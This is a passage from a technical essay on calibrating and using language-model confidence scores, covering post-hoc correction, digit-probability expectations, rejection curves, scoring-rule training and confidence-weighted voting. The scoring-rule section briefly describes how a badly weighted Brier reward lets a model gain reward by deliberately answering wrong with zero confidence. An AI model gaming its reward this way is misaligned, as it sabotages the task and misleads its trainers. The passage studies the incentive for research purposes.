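Other results also suggest that numeric scores are easy to correct. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), isotonic regression reduced the ECE of stated confidence in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. The average fell from 0.209 to 0.042, and the two exceptions already had an ECE below 0.015. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports large improvements from correcting token probabilities on maths questions with only 50 graded examples. With the same number of examples, a table of five levels would have an average of ten per level.

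Smooth corrections can also work for words, once a program has converted them to numbers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) represents each confidence expression as a distribution of readers' interpretations and applies Platt scaling to the average of that distribution. This worked better than temperature scaling, isotonic regression or histogram binning. Developers can therefore use either a table or a curve to correct both keyword levels and numbers. Levels are much easier to correct than numbers only if the developer insists on a separate estimate for every value.

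None of the smooth corrections adds information about which answers are right. A Platt curve with a positive slope keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC stays the same. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the slope was positive in all 22 combinations of model and task. A lookup table can change the order, because it gives "likely" a lower probability than "possible" if answers called "likely" are right less often. This is useful for models that use confidence words in an unexpected order, but with few graded answers the table may also swap two levels by chance.

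### Why a correction can fail on new questions

A calibration table or curve reflects the mix of questions that the developer graded. Suppose answers called "likely" are right 90% of the time on easy questions and 50% of the time on hard ones. If 80% of the "likely" answers in the graded sample are to easy questions, the table lists "likely" as 82%. If the product later gets harder questions, and only 20% of its "likely" answers are to easy ones, their accuracy is 58%, which is 24 percentage points below the table's figure. Grading a larger sample of the original questions wouldn't have prevented this error.

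This kind of drift affects tables for both words and numbers, as earlier sections described for hedges and for GPT-5.2's ratings of 95. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* found the same problem with fitted curves. Corrections carried over unevenly between datasets and models, and could work better in one direction than the other.

A developer could build a separate table for each kind of question, but each table would then have fewer graded answers. With five kinds of question and five levels, 500 answers leave 20 per entry, which gives a standard error of 0.09 at 80% accuracy. A Platt curve fitted to each kind would have 100 answers for estimating its two constants. Either way, the program has to recognise the kind of question, and the developer has to keep grading some new answers to notice when accuracy changes.

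### Reading the probabilities behind the digits

Another remedy keeps the 0-to-100 scale and uses information that the written number leaves out. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had models label texts and state their confidence on this scale. On SST-2, a set of film reviews to label as positive or negative, Qwen3-32B used only eight values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. More than half of its reports were 95.

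When a model writes 95, it also assigns probabilities to the digits it could have written instead. Merdjanovska and colleagues use these to calculate an expected value:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(first digit is d) + Σ d × P(second digit is d)

Each sum runs over the digits 0 to 9. Suppose the model gives the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8. After it writes the 9, it gives the second digit an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0. The first sum is 87 and the second is 4, so the confidence is 91 instead of 95.

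This calculation treats the two digits as independent, although the second depends on the first. The interface returns probabilities for the second digit only after the 9 that the model wrote. If the model would always have written a 5 after an 8, the exact expected value would be 0.7 × 94 + 0.3 × 85 = 91.3. The error is usually small because the first digit contributes most of the total.

The formula also covers only two-digit numbers. If the model might write 100, the formula counts the first digit, 1, as ten unless the program handles that case separately.

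The method produced far more distinct scores on all four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Texts | Distinct stated values | Distinct expected values | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Two levels of sentiment | 872 | 8 | 630 | 0.93 |
| SST-5 | Five levels of sentiment | 2,210 | 11 | 1,466 | 0.97 |
| ESCI | Relevance of a product to a search | 8,604 | 11 | 2,227 | 0.76 |
| Yahoo | Topic of a question | 6,000 | 12 | 1,869 | 0.90 |

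The extra values improved ranking only slightly, raising average AUROC from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. The expected value is usually close to the stated one, so if a model's stated scores are generally too high, its expected values will be too. A developer could correct this afterwards with Platt scaling, but a lookup table would help much less because each distinct score belonged to fewer than four texts on average.

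In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit on harder tasks. They tested Qwen3-8B on maths and programming problems, using a similar formula for decimals such as 0.9. Before any further training, AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.765 on maths and from 0.690 to 0.782 on code, while ECE fell by only 0.03 on each. Part of the larger gain may come from random sampling. Fan and colleagues sampled each number at a temperature of 0.7, and taking the expected value removes that randomness. Merdjanovska and colleagues used a temperature of 0, so they had no randomness to remove.

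The main practical limit is access to token probabilities. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stated values clustered in the same way, but they couldn't calculate expected values because the interface didn't provide these probabilities.

### Rejecting the least certain answers

Merdjanovska and colleagues judged the scores mainly by how well they supported rejection, in which a program keeps the confident answers and leaves the rest for a person. Raising the confidence threshold rejects more answers and should make the remaining ones more accurate. An accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy against the share of answers rejected, and a larger area under the curve (AUARC) is better. By convention, accuracy is 1 when the program rejects everything.

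A score with few values gives only a few points on the curve, so the researcher has to decide how to connect them. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between neighbouring points. Stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy at its current level until the next threshold the program could use.

The choice of interpolation greatly affects the AUARC of a constant score. Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right and rates them all 95. The program can either keep every answer, for an accuracy of 0.8, or reject every answer, where accuracy is 1 by convention. A straight line between those two points gives an AUARC of 0.9, even though the score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Stepwise interpolation gives 0.8.

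The table shows the average results for Qwen3-32B. Cost is relative to asking for the label alone.

| Source of the score | AUARC, linear | AUARC, stepwise | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four answers | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
| Stated number | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Stated number for the better of two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |
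| Average of four stated numbers | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Expected value of the digits | – | 0.736 | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 |

Among the original five methods, agreement among four answers ranks first with linear interpolation and last with stepwise interpolation. Agreement can take at most four values, so much of its linear curve consists of straight lines across thresholds that don't exist. It also fell from first to last with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The token probability of the label takes so many values that its result is the same with either interpolation, but its rank rises from last to third with stepwise interpolation.

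Random scores had a stepwise AUARC of 0.652, so the model's average accuracy must have been close to 0.65. A constant score would therefore get about 0.83 with linear interpolation, more than any method in the table. This is a good reason to avoid linear interpolation for confidence scores with few distinct values.

Stepwise interpolation slightly understates performance, though, because a program can reject some of the answers with the same score at random. In the first section's example of ten answers, six correct answers were rated "almost certain", and two correct and two wrong answers were rated "likely". AUARC is 0.92 with stepwise interpolation and 0.96 with linear. If the program rejects the "likely" answers one at a time in random order, the average AUARC is about 0.94. Some of the 0.023 gain in AUARC from the expected digits could therefore come from breaking ties, which would also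 explain why AUROC, which counts ties as half, rose by only 0.009.

The same issue affects the paper's most practical example. On SST-2, the stated numbers gave 97.9% accuracy when the program rejected 23.6% of the reviews, and 98.7% at the next threshold, which rejected 39.7%. A developer who required at least 98% therefore had to use the stricter threshold. With the expected values, rejecting 28.1% was enough, or about 100 fewer of the 872 reviews.

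But the looser threshold kept about 667 reviews, of which 14 had the wrong label, just one too many to meet the 98% accuracy target. The 140 or so reviews between the two thresholds included about seven errors. If the program had rejected 22 of those reviews at random, the expected accuracy would have reached 98% with only 26% of all reviews rejected. The example is good evidence that ties can make a program reject more reviews than necessary, but it doesn't show that the digit probabilities identified the errors.

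Asking for a single digit from 0 to 9 instead of a number from 0 to 100 had almost no effect on rejection. Stepwise AUARC for the stated number was 0.716 with the single digit and 0.713 on the 0–100 scale. For Claude, it was 0.773 and 0.771. A developer without access to token probabilities would therefore have lost nothing on these tasks by using ten values. A developer with access could take the expected value of the digit without assuming independence, although Merdjanovska and colleagues didn't test this.

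### Training with a scoring rule

A developer who can retrain the model can reward it for accurate confidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning on maths and similar tasks rewards only correct answers, so a lucky guess given with 99% confidence gets the same reward as a careful answer. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), this ordinary training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

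Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). It adds a proper scoring rule, which is a rule that gives the best expected score to a model that states the true probability. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

y − (q − y)²

The second term is the Brier score. For an answer with a probability p of being correct, the expected reward simplifies to

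p² − (q − p)²

The model does best by stating q = p, which earns p². Because p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Training must also reward correctness, because with the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Brier score alone, and its accuracy fell below 0.1% on all four datasets.

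The balance between the two terms matters too. If the developer doubles the weight of the Brier score, the best expected reward for an honest attempt becomes 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below one-half. On a hard question, the model can then get a higher reward, 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. On a version of the HotpotQA reading task with some source texts missing, accuracy on the hardest questions was 21% after training for correctness alone, 20% with the RLCR reward and 10% with the doubled Brier weight. On one maths dataset, however, the doubled weight did no harm, so a developer who tests on a single task could miss the problem.

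Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B once on HotpotQA and once on maths, then compared RLCR with ordinary training.

| Trained on | Tested on | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Ordinary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | Ordinary | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
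| Maths | Maths | Ordinary | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Maths | Maths | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Maths | Five other datasets | Ordinary | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Five other datasets | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

A lookup table could have reduced the ordinary model's ECE on HotpotQA, but the model's AUROC was 0.50, so the table would have given nearly every answer a probability of about 63%, which is not useful. RLCR also made the confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A separate classifier trained on the ordinary model's answers came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. On maths it had the same ECE as RLCR and a higher AUROC of 0.78, but it requires running a second large model.

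Training didn't make the models well calibrated on new questions. Their ECE of 0.21 to 0.25 on other datasets is about half that of the ordinary models, but still too high to treat their confidence scores as probabilities. Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they compared two sets of maths problems. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

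### Whether training removes the case for levels

A proper scoring rule also works with a short list of levels. Tan and colleagues proved that when a model can choose only certain values, under suitable rewards its best choice is one of the two values on either side of the true probability. If a program records five levels as 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and an answer has a 78% chance of being right, 0.7 has the best expected Brier score. Developers can therefore train a model to report either continuous scores or discrete levels.

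Wang and colleagues tested RLCR with four formats, both alone and after the preparatory training that taught the model to use the whole scale. The published results for RLCR alone are identical for the 21- and 101-probability scales, so they probably come from one run.

| Confidence format | Preparation | ECE, maths | ECE, general questions | AUROC, maths | AUROC, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
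| Low, medium, high | No | 0.177 | 0.241 | 0.736 | 0.642 |
| 0–9 | No | 0.147 | 0.263 | 0.790 | 0.670 |
| 21 or 101 probabilities | No | 0.141 | 0.328 | 0.818 | 0.687 |
| Low, medium, high | Yes | 0.159 | 0.203 | 0.796 | 0.677 |
| 0–9 | Yes | 0.141 | 0.167 | 0.841 | 0.694 |
| 21 probabilities | Yes | 0.121 | 0.193 | 0.861 | 0.712 |
| 101 probabilities | Yes | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.863 | 0.713 |

The model trained only on maths. On maths benchmarks, finer scales gave better calibration, especially after preparation. On general questions, the three words had the lowest ECE without preparation, and the 0–9 scale had the lowest after it. Finer scales always ranked answers at least as well as coarser ones, but most of the improvement came from going from three values to 21. Training therefore weakens the case for keyword levels on the kind of questions the model trained on, but it doesn't make 101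 values the best choice everywhere.

Models trained with scoring rules also still report few distinct numbers unless the training specifically corrects this. Fan and colleagues counted the thresholds available after RLCR training and found 15 on maths and 12 on code. Their own method, CREDO, gave 372 and 932. It doesn't use a numeric scale at all. The model ends its response with one of two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and the program calculates

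confidence = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low))

CREDO trained this confidence value directly towards a target that combined the answer's correctness with the share of the model's eight attempts that were correct. On maths, its ECE was 0.103, compared with 0.159 for RLCR, and its AUROC was 0.933, compared with 0.831. When the least confident fifth of answers was removed, accuracy was 96.2% for CREDO and 91.0% for RLCR. Some of that difference comes from better answers, because CREDO also used confidence to weight its training examples.

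Good calibration depended on both the two token probabilities and the matching training. ECE on maths was 0.262 when Fan and colleagues kept the two tokens but trained them only through rewards, and 0.251 when they kept the direct training but used the expected value of digits instead of the two tokens. The full method's ECE was 0.094 in the same test. The finest and best-calibrated scores in these maths tests came from a prompt with only two levels, but a program could get them only by reading the probabilities, since the written token was just "high" or "low".

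## Using the scores as weights and votes

A program that rejects answers below a threshold only checks whether each score falls below it. If the program adds scores together instead, their exact sizes matter, and one inflated score can outweigh several accurate ones.

### The ideal weight for a vote

Suppose several models answer a yes-or-no question, yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and the models make their mistakes independently. A model that is right with probability p is p/(1 − p) times as likely to answer yes when yes is correct as when no is correct. These ratios multiply across independent votes, so their logarithms add. The ideal weight for a vote is therefore its log-odds:

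w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The program adds up the weights on each side and picks the side with the larger total.

| Chance of being right | Ideal weight |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.79 | 1.32 |
| 0.85 | 1.73 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 1 | Infinite |

The weight rises steeply as the score approaches 1, where most of the scores that models report fall. Raising a score from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70 to the weight, compared with 0.04 for raising it from 0.50 to 0.51. A vote with a confidence of 1 outweighs any number of less confident votes.

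In Dai and Wang's measurements, GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers it rated 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79% of those it rated 100. If the same accuracies held on a yes-or-no question, the correct log-odds weights for these votes would be 1.73 and 1.32, but taking the scores at face value gives 2.94 and infinity.

Suppose Gemini answers yes with a confidence of 100, GPT-5.2 answers no with 95, and the program caps every score at 0.99 to avoid infinite weights. Yes wins by 4.60 to 2.94, which implies an 84% chance that yes is correct. If the weights are computed from the measured accuracies instead, no wins by 1.73 to 1.32, and the chance that yes is correct falls to 40%.

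A short list of levels with measured accuracies limits this error. A developer can keep every weight finite by adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to the graded answers at each level. The largest possible weight for a level with n graded answers is then ln(n + 1), or 4.62 for 100 answers. At 85% accuracy, the weight's standard error is about 0.28 with 100 graded answers and about 1.25 with five.

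Labelled ranges offer some protection even without graded answers, because the top range has a midpoint of 0.95, which limits the weight of any answer to 2.94. But a developer can get the same protection by capping a continuous score at 0.95. Both methods give too little weight to answers that really are 99% likely to be right.

If every vote has the same score, weighted voting gives the same result as a majority vote. Small differences between scores often have no effect either. For example, if the votes have true accuracies of 0.79 and 0.85, their ideal weights are 1.32 and 1.73. Four votes at the higher weight outweigh five at the lower, but three don't outweigh four, so with fewer than nine votes the weights can only break ties.

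Some programs use the confidence score itself as the weight. This keeps the weights finite but makes them even more alike. If all the scores are between 0.9 and 1, a minority needs at least ten votes to win.

The log-odds formula is also valid only if the mistakes are independent. If ten votes at 0.90 all agree, the formula gives odds of about 3.5 billion to one that they are right. Ten answers from the same model can easily share a mistake, so the true odds may be far lower.

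With more than two possible answers, the ideal weights are proportionally closer together. If there are K answers and mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong ones, every weight increases by ln(K − 1). With four answers, the weights for accuracies of 0.79 and 0.85 become 2.42 and 2.83.

### Voting among repeated answers

Many programs have one model answer a question several times and choose the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, tested whether confidence scores improve these votes. They used nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters on four sets of maths, knowledge and reasoning questions. Each model wrote 30 answers to each question and rated each one afterwards, so they could compare rating methods on the same answers.

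They gave an answer with confidence cᵢ the weight

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ / T) / Σ exp(cⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all the sampled answers to that question. The setting T controls how much confidence matters. When T is very large, all the weights are nearly equal and the majority wins. When T is close to zero, the most confident answer wins regardless of the others.

The ratio between two weights depends only on the difference between their scores. If T is 0.05, raising a score by 0.05 multiplies the weight by 2.7, whether the score goes from 0.90 to 0.95 or from 0.95 to 1. Unlike the log-odds, this rule never gives an infinite weight. But choosing T requires some graded answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues chose it separately for each model and rating method, using a tenth of the data.

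They compared four sources of confidence:

- a written rating of 0 or 1
- a written rating from 0 to 100
- the average token probability of the whole response, adjusted for its length
- the probability that the model gives to the token "1" when it has to rate its answer 0 or 1, a method called P(True)

The table shows averages over all the models and datasets. "Matching votes" is the number of answers that ordinary majority voting needed to equal the accuracy of ten weighted answers. The ECE figures are for scores already corrected with temperature scaling.

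| Source of confidence | Matching votes | Relative gain in accuracy | ECE | Correct answer scored higher than wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written 0 or 1 | 11.1 | 0.2% | 0.005 | 52.2% |
| Written 0–100 | 14.4 | 0.4% | 0.046 | 56.1% |
| Response probability | 14.6 | 0.8% | 0.090 | 59.0% |
| P(True) | 18.6 | 1.1% | 0.030 | 62.3% |

Confidence weighting improved accuracy only slightly, but it saved many votes. After the first ten answers, majority voting improves so slowly that even a small gain takes several more answers.

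The 0–100 scale was more useful than the two-level rating, which supports using finer scales for voting, but the experiment didn't test a list of five or ten levels. The best method also used a prompt with only two levels. The written 0 or 1 was worth about one extra vote, while the probability behind it was worth almost nine. As with CREDO, the prompt can be coarse if the program can read a finer signal from the token probabilities.

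The formula also worked better than using the scores directly as weights. Ten answers weighted by their unadjusted 0–100 ratings were worth 12.5 ordinary votes, compared with 14.4 under the formula. For P(True), the figures were 14.8 and 18.6. The P(True) scores were very close together, so it took a small T to turn their differences into useful weights.

The best-calibrated source, the written 0 or 1, was the least useful for voting. Xia and colleagues showed in a simulation that scores can be well calibrated just because they reflect how easy each question is. Such scores are the same for every answer to a question, so they have no effect on the vote.

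The last column of the table shows a measure like AUROC that compares only answers to the same question, which is the comparison that matters for voting. The published formula gives no credit for ties, but the 52.2% for two-level ratings is plausible only if ties counted as half. The four methods rank in the same order on this measure as in their voting results.

Small differences in P(True) also carried some information. For one Gemma 2 model on maths problems, the chance that the higher-scored of two answers was right rose almost steadily with the gap between their scores. Rounding the scores to a few levels would remove some of that information.

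### Harder questions and search agents

Written confidence did worse in a test of newer reasoning models. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) used five models on one science benchmark and three maths competitions. The researchers calculated AUROC separately for each problem that had both right and wrong answers, then averaged the results.

For 0–100 ratings, AUROC averaged 0.53 across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, ranging from 0.44 to 0.61. In three combinations it was below 0.5, so wrong answers tended to have higher ratings than right ones. Weighting votes by such ratings would probably improve accuracy little and could reduce it.

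P(True) averaged only 0.57. For Ministral 3 14B, it was below 0.5 on all four benchmarks, although the same method had worked best for Taubenfeld and colleagues. A source of confidence that improves votes for one model may therefore not improve them for another.

Iwase and colleagues got better results from a score with only three values. They cut off the last quarter of a model's reasoning, had the model write the ending again, and compared the two answers. An answer scored 1 if it appeared both times, 1/2 if it appeared once, and 0 if it didn't appear. This score had an average AUROC of 0.69 and was the best of the six methods in 15 of the 20 combinations.

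The score works because models reproduced right answers more often than wrong ones. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, the rates were 66% and 22%. If a question has only two possible answers, pairs that disagree add the same weight to both sides and cancel out. With enough samples, the right answer wins if

π × r_C > (1 − π) × r_W

where π is the share of first answers that are right, and r_C and r_W are the rates at which the model reproduces right and wrong answers. With rates of 66% and 22%, the right answer wins if it makes up more than about 25% of first answers, compared with 50% under majority voting. Real questions often have more than two possible answers, so this threshold is only a guide.

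Weighting votes by this score took a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens to reach the accuracy at which majority voting stops improving. A score with three values can therefore be a much better voting weight than one with 101 values if it contains more information about which answer to the same question is right.

Scores can also have many different values and still be too similar to affect a vote. *Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So and colleagues, 2026) found this in search agents, models that look up documents over several steps before answering. The study tested five models on four benchmarks, with eight attempts per question. It weighted the votes using DeepConf, a method that uses token probabilities to score each attempt by its least confident stretch of text.

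When an agent copies words from a document it has just read, those words have high probabilities whether or not the document answers the question. One model copied 93% of its content words in a typical attempt, so its different attempts at the same question had similar scores. Differences between attempts at the same question accounted for 20% of the variation in scores on questions with the most copying, compared with 39% on those with the least.

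Weighting votes with DeepConf gave higher accuracy than a simple majority vote in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, tied in six and did worse in two. Accuracy rose by 0.9 percentage points on average. Because each comparison used at most about 150 questions, many of the gains amount to one more correct answer.

Kook and colleagues then weighted each attempt by the share of words in its final answer that appeared in the best-matching document it had retrieved. This raised average accuracy by 3.3 points over a simple majority vote and did at least as well as DeepConf in every combination. They didn't test written confidence, but weighted voting would also become a simple majority vote if a model rated nearly every attempt 95.

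### Confidence as a weight in training

Confidence can also determine how much a model learns from each of its answers. In CREDO, the training method described in the previous section, Fan and colleagues have a model make eight attempts at each question. They multiply the training signal for each answer by

w = 1 + κ × (s − s̄)

Here s is the gap between the outcome (1 or 0) and the model's confidence, s̄ is the average gap over the eight attempts, and κ sets the strength of the weighting. Surprising results, such as a confident wrong answer, therefore have more influence.

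Suppose six attempts are right, two are wrong, and the model rates all eight 0.95. With κ at 0.5, each right answer has a weight of 0.89 and each wrong one a weight of 1.34. Because the ratings are all the same, the weights depend only on whether the answer is right. If the ratings varied, a wrong answer rated 0.95 would have more influence than a wrong answer rated 0.30.

Fan and colleagues added this weighting to RLCR and to DCPO, a similar method that rewards the answer and the confidence separately. They took the confidence either from the written number or from the expected value of its digits. Each figure below comes from a single training run.

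| Training method | Confidence used for weighting | Accuracy, maths | Accuracy, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | None | 68.2% | 53.9% |
| RLCR | Written number | 70.1% | 54.5% |
| RLCR | Expected value of digits | 69.7% | 54.2% |
| DCPO | None | 71.5% | 57.9% |
| DCPO | Written number | 71.6% | 58.1% |
| DCPO | Expected value of digits | 69.0% | 56.0% |
| CREDO | None | 72.1% | 57.2% |
| CREDO | Probabilities of two tokens | 75.3% | 61.4% |

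The weighting helped CREDO the most. Fan and colleagues conclude that written numbers produced too few distinct weights for the method to have much effect. That is probably part of the explanation, but the quality of the confidence scores must matter too, because the expected digits gave nearly every attempt its own weight and still did worse than the written numbers in all four comparisons.

Some of the differences could also be due to chance. In the main experiments, accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the method and task. This variation is large enough to explain most of the changes for RLCR and DCPO.

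### Human labels for the strength of a preference

Preference strength raises a similar problem. Developers often train a reward model, which scores a language model's responses, on people's choices between pairs of responses. A choice shows which response someone preferred but not by how much. For some datasets, people therefore also label each preference "slight" or "clear".

A developer could turn these labels into fixed weights, such as 1 and 2, but one person's "slight" may be another's "clear". Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use only the order of the labels and compare them only within one person's judgements. If s₁ is the reward model's score difference for a clear preference and s₂ is its score difference for a slight one, training tries to increase

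e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

The first fraction is largest when the clear preference has a much bigger score difference than the slight one. The second increases as the reward model more strongly favours the response that the person slightly preferred. The formula doesn't specify how much stronger a clear preference should be.

The researchers tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset of preferences from 227 people, with four judgements of each pair of responses. They trained reward models with 30 random seeds and tested them on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. Using the "slight" and "clear" labels improved accuracy by 0.6 percentage points over ordinary training, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.414). Ranking preferences by how much the four people agreed improved accuracy by 3.0 points.

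Kaufmann and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak result. The first is that few preferences could be compared, because the method needs two different labels from the same person and one label was much more common than the other. The second is that people may be unreliable at judging how strong their own preferences are. Agreement combines the judgements of several people, so individual errors matter less. These labels came from people, but a model that calls nearly every preference "clear" would cause the same shortage of comparisons.

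A simulation with known preference strengths gives clearer evidence for ranks. Kaufmann and colleagues generated response times that were shorter for stronger preferences, then multiplied the times in each group of judgements by a random factor to imitate fast and slow people. Training on the ranks of the times within each group needed 61% to 83% of the data to match the accuracy of ordinary training, which ignores the times. A method that converted the times directly into strengths did worse than ordinary training because it didn't allow for differences in speed. Kaufmann and colleagues note that direct conversion would be reasonable if everyone worked at the same speed and the exact relationship between time and strength were known.

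### Strengths in argument graphs

An argument graph records which arguments in a debate support or attack others. Each argument has a base score from 0 to 1, which is its strength before the program considers the other arguments. In a step called propagation, the program raises an argument's score to reflect its supporters, lowers it to reflect its attackers, and passes the new score on to any arguments further along the graph.

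Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, illustrate it with a debate about a carbon tax. The argument that the tax reduces emissions has a base score of 0.7. A supporting argument has a strength of 0.8 and an attacking one has 0.6. The program subtracts the total strength of the attackers from that of the supporters to get α = 0.2, then calculates

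E = α² / (1 + α²) = 0.038

Because α is positive, the final strength is E + (1 − E) × 0.7 = 0.712. If α were negative, it would be (1 − E) × 0.7.

If a model gave all the arguments a base score of 0.8, the supporter and attacker would cancel each other out. Adding a second attacker with the same score would lower the final strength to 0.49. With equal base scores, the result depends on how many arguments are on each side and how they connect, much as a vote with equal weights becomes a majority count.

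Alfano and colleagues wrote ten test debates and had Qwen2.5 7B rate the strength of each argument. In one debate, all seven arguments received either 0.8 or 0.9. The researchers then used token probabilities to adjust the ratings, raising a rating if the argument's wording was more predictable to the model than average and lowering it if the wording was less predictable. Over the ten debates, the adjustment lowered the average rating from 0.76 to 0.74 and raised the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.25.

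The adjusted scores are more spread out, but that doesn't show they are more accurate or, as the researchers describe them, more meaningful. The adjustment sets predictability to 1 for the most predictable argument in each debate and 0 for the least predictable, so even meaningless differences in wording would spread the scores out. Predictable wording is also a doubtful sign of a strong argument. The score for an appeal to the economic reality for "the people of Birmingham" fell from 0.9 to 0.40, perhaps partly because few models would predict that city. The researchers didn't compare either the original or the adjusted scores with human ratings.

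The evidence for using token probabilities is better when the task is to decide how arguments relate to each other. Alfano and colleagues defined the strength of an attack as the probability of "attack" minus the combined probability of "support" and "unrelated", and defined the strength of support in the same way. With this method, 7% of attacks were by speakers on their own arguments, compared with 18% when the model chose the relation directly. The share of supporting links that connected different speakers was 1% instead of 15%. The lower figures are more plausible because people seldom attack their own case or support their opponent's. However, the prompt named the speakers, so the model may have relied on the names instead of the arguments.

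*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses keyword levels for the base scores. Three small models write arguments for and against a factual claim, and GPT-4o mini rates each argument with a label that a program converts to a fixed number.

The seven labels run from "certain" (0.95) down to "uncertain" (0.05) in equal steps of 0.15, with "moderately certain" in the middle at 0.50. According to the prompt, the label should reflect how persuasive the argument is, so the words for certainty describe the argument's strength.

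Under MArgE's propagation rule, inflated scores can make a majority count for less. Two supporters with scores a and b have a combined strength of a + b − ab. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has two supporters and one attacker. If all three arguments are "moderately certain" (0.5), the supporters' combined strength is 0.75 and the attacker's is 0.5, so the claim rises by half the difference, to 0.63. If all three are "certain" (0.95), the strengths are 0.9975 and 0.95, and the claim rises only to 0.52. If GPT-4o mini called almost every argument "certain", the number of arguments on each side would hardly matter.

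The accuracy of the final verdicts depended more on the rating of the claim itself. When Ng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate the claim instead of starting it at 0.5, accuracy rose by an average of 13 percentage points. With two layers of arguments, the full system was right on 83.7%, 80.4% and 73.3% of claims in three datasets. GPT-4o mini alone was right on 80.2%, 79.4% and 76.0%, so adding the arguments helped on two datasets and hurt on the third.

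MArgE did better than an earlier system in which models gave their own confidence in each argument. But MArgE also changed how the models wrote the arguments and which model rated them, so the comparison can't show whether the labels helped. The propagation rule also affected accuracy. With the rule from the carbon-tax example, accuracy was three to six points lower on two datasets when GPT-4o mini rated the claim.

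### When to use ranks or equal weights

Equal weights are safer when a developer has no graded answers, or when the scores barely separate right and wrong answers to the same question. If the votes have similar true accuracies, weighting them equally loses little, whereas log-odds weights computed from inflated scores can let one vote decide the result.

Ranks are safer than raw scores when each model or person orders cases sensibly but uses the scale differently. A developer could rank each model's confidence against its own earlier scores, so that Gemini's usual 100 wouldn't automatically outweigh GPT-5.2's usual 95. Tied scores need the same rank, or the program would create differences that the model never reported. Ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores, so they are a poor choice when a developer has measured the accuracy at each level.

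Showing that weighted voting is better than a simple majority can take many graded questions. Suppose the two methods choose different answers on 5% of questions, with weighting right on 3% and the majority right on 2%. The gain is one percentage point, and a developer would need about 2,000 graded questions for it to reach two standard errors. Those questions must be separate from the ones used to set the weights.

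A developer can test an argument graph by making all the base scores equal and running the propagation again, like the test for causal maps that replaces every weight with 1 or −1. If the conclusion stays the same, it doesn't depend on the model's strength ratings. If it changes, the developer needs human ratings of the arguments before relying on either result.
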